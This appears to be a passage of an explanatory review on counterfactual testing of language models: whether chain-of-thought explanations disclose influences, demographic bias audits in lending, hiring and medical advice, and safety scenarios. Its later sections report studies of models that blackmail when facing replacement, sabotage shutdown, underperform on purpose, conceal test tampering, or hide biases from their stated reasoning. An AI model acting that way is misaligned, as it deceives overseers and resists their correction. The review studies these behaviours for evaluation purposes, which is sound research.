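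All 22 gender effects the system reported favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The system often tested the same bias in the same model with differently worded edits, so these are not 43 separate discoveries. Still, the direction was the same across three tasks and models from several developers, so it is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

Arcuschin and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain concepts without mentioning them. The system found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. In 40 further cases, the instructions told the model to state the bias openly, and the system correctly reported no hidden biases.

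Real biases are harder to judge, because their effects are small and many decisions change by chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 loan applications, mentioning a religion turns 85 rejections into approvals and 48 approvals into rejections, a net gain of 37 approvals, or 3.7 percentage points. If the 48 changes in the unexpected direction are due to chance, about 48 of the 85 probably are too. Religion would then have mattered in only about 37 of the 133 changed decisions. A model that cited religion every time it mattered, and never otherwise, would cite it in about 28% of the changed decisions, and the system would still report a hidden bias. Asking the model for several decisions on each version of an application would help separate the real changes from the random ones.

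The system can also miss a misleading explanation, because it counts a concept as cited even when the reasoning dismisses it. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok 4.1 Fast the most transparent of the seven models. It often discussed applicants' demographics, and in the loan task it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics did change the decision, that explanation would be worse than one that didn't mention them, but the system would not flag it.

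### Can a model report everything that affects it?

Critics of these tests argue that a concept can affect an answer without being a reason the model could have given. *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, including some they aren't aware of. In the bake-sale question, the effect of wealth is a difference between answers to two prompts. The model sees only one of them, so to report the effect it would have to know how it would have answered the other.

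Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one. A short text can't list everything that went into an answer, so the reasons an explanation gives can still be true if it leaves out a hint. Barez and colleagues are stricter. They require a faithful explanation to disclose all the relevant causes, although it needn't match the internal computation step by step.

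To test whether the omissions were a matter of brevity, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$. They take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness. But any mention rate above zero produces a rise. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

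$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more samples hardly helped the smaller models, probably because these models almost never mentioned those hints.

Their other experiment is more informative. It applies Pearl's natural indirect effect to the written reasoning. Let $p(x, r)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question $x$ followed by reasoning $r$. They took reasoning $r_h$, which the model had written with the hint present but which didn't mention it, and attached it to the question without the hint:

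$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(x, r_h) - p(x, r)\,\big]$$

With the professor's hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models in the main experiment, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence. This doesn't show that the stated reasons were the model's own, because an argument for D makes D more likely whatever led the model to write it, and here the hint led the model to write it.

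Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, keep a response fixed, add a suggestion to the prompt, and measure how the probability of each next word changes. This can show which steps of the reasoning the suggestion affects, even when the response never mentions it.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. A bank that reads a model's reasoning to catch religious discrimination will miss it if the reasoning leaves out religion, whether the model hid the influence or couldn't detect it. But an omission is weak evidence that the rest of the explanation is false. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the real process behind an answer is usually unknown, so there is nothing to compare the whole explanation with.

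### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another approach is to judge an explanation by its usefulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. Five language models acted as observers. They predicted how another model would classify, for example, a second patient with a slightly different record, first without the explanation of the original answer and then with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the observers' accuracy without and with the explanation, the score is the share of the possible improvement that it provides:

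$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.33. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations helped for every model.

Much of that help may come from reading any sensible argument for the answer, rather than from the model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 0.359 to 0.317, and the other families lost even less. These small drops show that a model's own explanations do contain something extra.

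Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although the numbers were still equal. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

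An explanation can fail this test without being false. Each model answered each question only once, so some changes of answer will be random, and a model may also weigh its reasons differently in the new case. To estimate this randomness, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from Qwen3 32B. An observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have scored only 0.778. The actual score was 0.356, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

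Mayne and colleagues also criticise testing explanations with one-concept edits, because such edits can't show whether an explanation captures how concepts work together. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. Their own test avoids this by comparing real records that differ in up to two features, but when two features differ, a changed answer can't be traced to either one.

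Developers could also train models to pass such tests. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let an observer predict their answers to changed questions. The training raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of planted hints by about 35 points, but observers' accuracy on more general changes to the question rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, which suggests that the models had mostly learned to disclose the kind of influence they were trained on.

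## Finding which details change a decision or trigger unwanted behaviour

Explanations of a model's decision can leave out a decisive concept, so an employer or hospital that wants to know whether the model treats people equally has to test its decisions. Auditors do this by changing an attribute that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's race, and checking whether the decision changes. Safety researchers make similar edits to scenarios in which a model misbehaves, to find which detail triggers the misbehaviour. In both cases, the rest of the prompt can affect the result as much as the edit does.

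### An early audit of 70 decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a work visa or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. A language model wrote a paragraph about each case, with gaps for the person's age, race and gender. The researchers discarded 26 of its 96 drafts, including some that mentioned children and could have contradicted an inserted age such as 90. They filled the gaps with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 135 versions of each paragraph, or 9,450 prompts. In a separate test, the researchers used a name to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

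Each group's score is its log-odds of "yes" minus those for a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 corresponds to a rise from a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60. When the prompt implied race through a name instead of stating it, the effects of race were smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

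The pattern held when a model rewrote the paragraphs in other styles, though emotional language strengthened it and a formal list weakened it. Stating that discrimination is illegal, or telling the model to ignore the demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The decisions otherwise stayed close to the originals, so a sentence or two seemed to fix most of the problem. Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that results might differ with the longer documents real users might supply, such as résumés.

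### Bias that appears with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in a prompt more like an employer's. They used Tamkin and colleagues' paragraphs and about 110 real IT résumés, and included one of four such instructions in every prompt. In the bare versions of the prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was 2 percentage points or less for all four open-weight models.

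They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

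The added text contains several concepts, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted all of Meta's language about diversity, the most obvious possible cause.

Some of the increase may come from the model's overall acceptance rate. Suppose a Black candidate's name always raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.4. A candidate with a 50% chance gains 10 points, while one with a 98% chance gains less than 1. If a model accepts nearly everyone under a bare template, the template would hide a preference that a stricter prompt reveals. A prompt can also be too strict. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so the researchers used an older Claude model for that test. Reporting the effects in log-odds as well would help show whether the preference itself became stronger.

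Applicants would face the 11-point gap whatever its cause, so finding no gap with a bare template isn't enough to approve a model for use in hiring. An employer would do better to audit its own prompt with its real job descriptions and past applications, and to repeat the audit whenever the prompt changes. Even the more realistic prompts that Karvonen and Marks used typically had no detailed job description.

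*Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of models that summarise résumés, notes that authentic résumés may differ in style or signs of quality in ways that correlate with demographic groups, and that these differences could amplify bias. Changing only the name isolates the name's effect, so it misses any disadvantage that comes from those differences.

Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank sharply when the researchers shifted the models' internal activations to a midpoint between those for Black and white people, which suggests that inferred race caused much of it. The same technique kept every gap they measured below 2.5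 points. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer using a commercial model couldn't apply it.

The direction of bias also depends on the model's age. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* audited 14 models from GPT-3.5 onwards and found that the racial gap reversed across generations, with gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants. The only model that favoured white names also favoured male ones. The racial gaps are much smaller than the largest ones Karvonen and Marks found, but the studies used different prompts and models, so they don't contradict each other.

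### Typos, tone and gender in patient messages

Medical audits can also change details that aren't demographic. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways that shouldn't affect their treatment. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after excluding conditions specific to one sex. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message three times. Another model then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

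The table covers the advice to manage at home. Each figure is the increase, in percentage points, over the changes that occur when a model answers the original message again.

| Edit to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Less care when a clinician advised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
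| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Adding extra spaces or using lower-case letters changes the advice nearly as often as swapping gender does, and the margins of error are about 3 points. These formatting edits serve as controls, and they suggest that much of what looks like gender bias is sensitivity to any change in the text. The effect of colourful language stands out more, but a small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote those edits, and making a message more dramatic can easily make the symptoms sound different.

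The edits shifted advice towards managing at home by about 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported this as a 7 to 9 percent increase, but that range covers changes in either direction. The 5-point shift is still worrying because wrongly keeping a patient at home usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment. The article also mentions follow-up work in which the same edits didn't affect the accuracy of human clinicians. If that result holds up, the edits left enough information to treat the patients correctly.

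Gourabathina and colleagues found better evidence of gender bias when they checked whether the same edit harmed women more than men. With extra spaces added to the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. General sensitivity to formatting can't explain this difference, because the edit was the same for both groups. But the men and women had different illnesses, which might explain it. Adding the same spaces to a male and a female version of each message would show whether gender is the cause.

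Larger audits have found that stated demographics can have strong effects. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for others, although the clinical details were the same. It is hard to attribute an effect this large to wording.

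*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* compares pairs of case descriptions that differ in one demographic detail, and notes that this design can't show why a model responded to that detail. For example, doctors have historically underdiagnosed anorexia in men. A model that diagnoses it less often in men might have learned that bias, or it might be treating the recorded rates as the true ones, and editing the patient's sex gives the same result either way.

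As with race on a CV, it is safer to compare two patients with different demographic labels than a labelled patient with an unlabelled one. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three models on 705 dental X-rays, with ten combinations of race and sex and two control prompts. It warns that a control prompt is still one particular prompt and doesn't represent the absence of information.

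### Separating the pressures in a test scenario

Safety researchers place models in simulated workplaces and watch for actions the people in charge wouldn't want. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The study tested two of the scenario's many details separately. Misconduct increased when the model's goal conflicted with the company's, and also when the model was threatened with replacement.

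Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, extended this approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could, for example, hide a message that recommended discontinuing it. In each one, they varied up to 12 details independently, such as the threat, the goal conflict, the presence of human oversight and the date. Over 600,000 runs on 23 models, they estimated the effect of each detail with a logistic regression, where $p$ is the chance of misconduct:

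$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $F_i$ is the value of detail $i$, $c_i$ is its effect, and $b$ is a starting level that depends on the model and the scenario. A detail that doubles the odds of misconduct has the same $c_i$ whether it raises the rate from 1% to 2% or from 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. A goal or a goal conflict increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences. But a goal conflict often took up several paragraphs, while the details about consequences were more subtle, so the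 models may have missed them.

A large effect doesn't show a bad motive either. In one scenario, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking counted as misconduct, though a cautious human assistant might do the same.

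Järviniemi and colleagues also describe how this kind of research can mislead. Misconduct was so rare in their first scenarios that they had to revise them until it appeared, and they believe this is common practice. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of a scenario that contains a threat. The model misbehaves in about 2% of runs in most versions, but in 20% of runs in one of them because of some incidental feature of its wording. The researchers keep that version and write a copy without the threat. If the copy also changes that feature, misconduct falls back towards 2%, and the researchers would attribute the drop to removing the threat, even if the threat had no effect. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of details and randomly chosen models.

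### Self-preservation or an unclear instruction

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. This looks like self-preservation, but the user had made two incompatible requests, and the models may have guessed wrongly which mattered more.

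Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 write-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tests this by editing the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
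| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

Anything other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

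The last row is the best evidence against a general drive to survive. A model with such a drive should resist a shutdown whether or not it has finished its work, but all three models resisted only when work remained.

The row about replacement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the threat only to the version where Gemini already complied every time. The clear instruction in that version may have overridden a mild preference for survival. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would be a more sensitive test, because the rate could rise or fall.

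The edit that raised compliance from 84% to 100% settled the priority and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes stopped, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been attempts to obey.

One reader raises a deeper objection in the comments under the write-up, arguing that clarifying the instruction doesn't show that ambiguity caused the resistance. The model may have recognised that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, and resisted for that reason until a stronger instruction outweighed it. Safety researchers have long worried about this reasoning because it applies to almost any goal. Someone replying accepts that the model may have reasoned this way about its task, but sees no evidence that it values survival in general.

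The edit can't settle this, because "shutdown takes priority" both removes an ambiguity and adds a stronger command. A useful extra test would be to tell the model that the user no longer needs the remaining answers, without adding a command about the shutdown. If the resistance disappeared, the unfinished task would be the likely cause. If it continued, neither the task nor confusion about priorities would be a good explanation.

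Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Clearer instructions changed the behaviour but didn't eliminate resistance, and models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording, it worked less well than DeepMind's, so a failure to remove the behaviour may reflect the particular wording more than the model's motives.

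### Failing a test on purpose

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to deliberate underperformance. DeepSeek-R1 took an easy arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. It scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, which looks like self-protection.

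The prompt also said that the researchers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model. R1 often quoted this sentence in its reasoning and concluded that the researchers wanted a low score. After they removed the sentence and made other changes, R1 underperformed in only 4.2% of runs. The rate for o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion fully explained the behaviour, but their edits also weakened the possible motive of avoiding consequences. One version labelled the section on consequences as something models should ignore. Another moved it to a list of past changes at the end of the document, with a note that it was no longer in the main text. A model acting to avoid the consequences might therefore have stopped doing so. Leaving the section alone and adding "We want your best score" would separate the two explanations better. The conclusion is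 also less certain for o3, because OpenAI doesn't show its full reasoning.

### When several details contribute

A single edit can mislead when a model has several reasons to act. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve an email seeking investment. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this to the investors without being asked. When harmless text replaced the surveillance details, the model never raised such concerns.

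Removing the ethical content by changing the target of the surveillance from people to vehicles lowered the rate to 35%. Most other single edits lowered it by about 10 points. The rate came close to zero (3%) only when the researchers combined several edits.

In the original scenario, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only slightly, from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose, including a hint that the company was misleading investors, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. As in the sauna example, the presence of one reason can hide the effect of another. Järviniemi and colleagues' regression would not capture this, because it adds up the effects of individual details and has no term for combinations.

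The recipient also mattered. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board, but only 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that the disclosures were meant to protect people with money at stake. That is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes the purpose of the email, and many people who object to surveillance wouldn't mention it to a landlord.

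The researchers checked what an edit had changed by asking the model to justify its actions. After the edit to the ethical content, the justifications no longer mentioned human rights, as intended, but 26% still mentioned ethics in some form. The edit had therefore removed most but not all of the ethical motive.

In another scenario, DeepSeek-R1 found a note whose writer admitted making the model's maths test too easy, so that the military would not use the model in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when it came from a human whistleblower. The difference was much smaller in other models. Singh and colleagues conclude that R1 concealed the tampering to stay consistent with its earlier self, a reason it often gives in its written reasoning.

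Changing the author of the note also changes who would get into trouble, so R1 might have been protecting itself. Testing a note from another company's model would help distinguish consistency from self-protection. In its note, the copy also said it had hidden the tampering, which gave R1 an example to follow. Kroiz and colleagues advise against scenarios that supply both a bad action and a reason for it, because the model may only be following the suggestion.

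Developers use similar edits in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, the label raised the scores from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, showed clearer favouritism. Because the edit changes only the stated author, differences in transcript quality can't explain the result. The test doesn't show whether a model favours Claude out of loyalty or because it associates Claude's name with good work. Testing the name of another highly rated model as well would help to distinguish the two.
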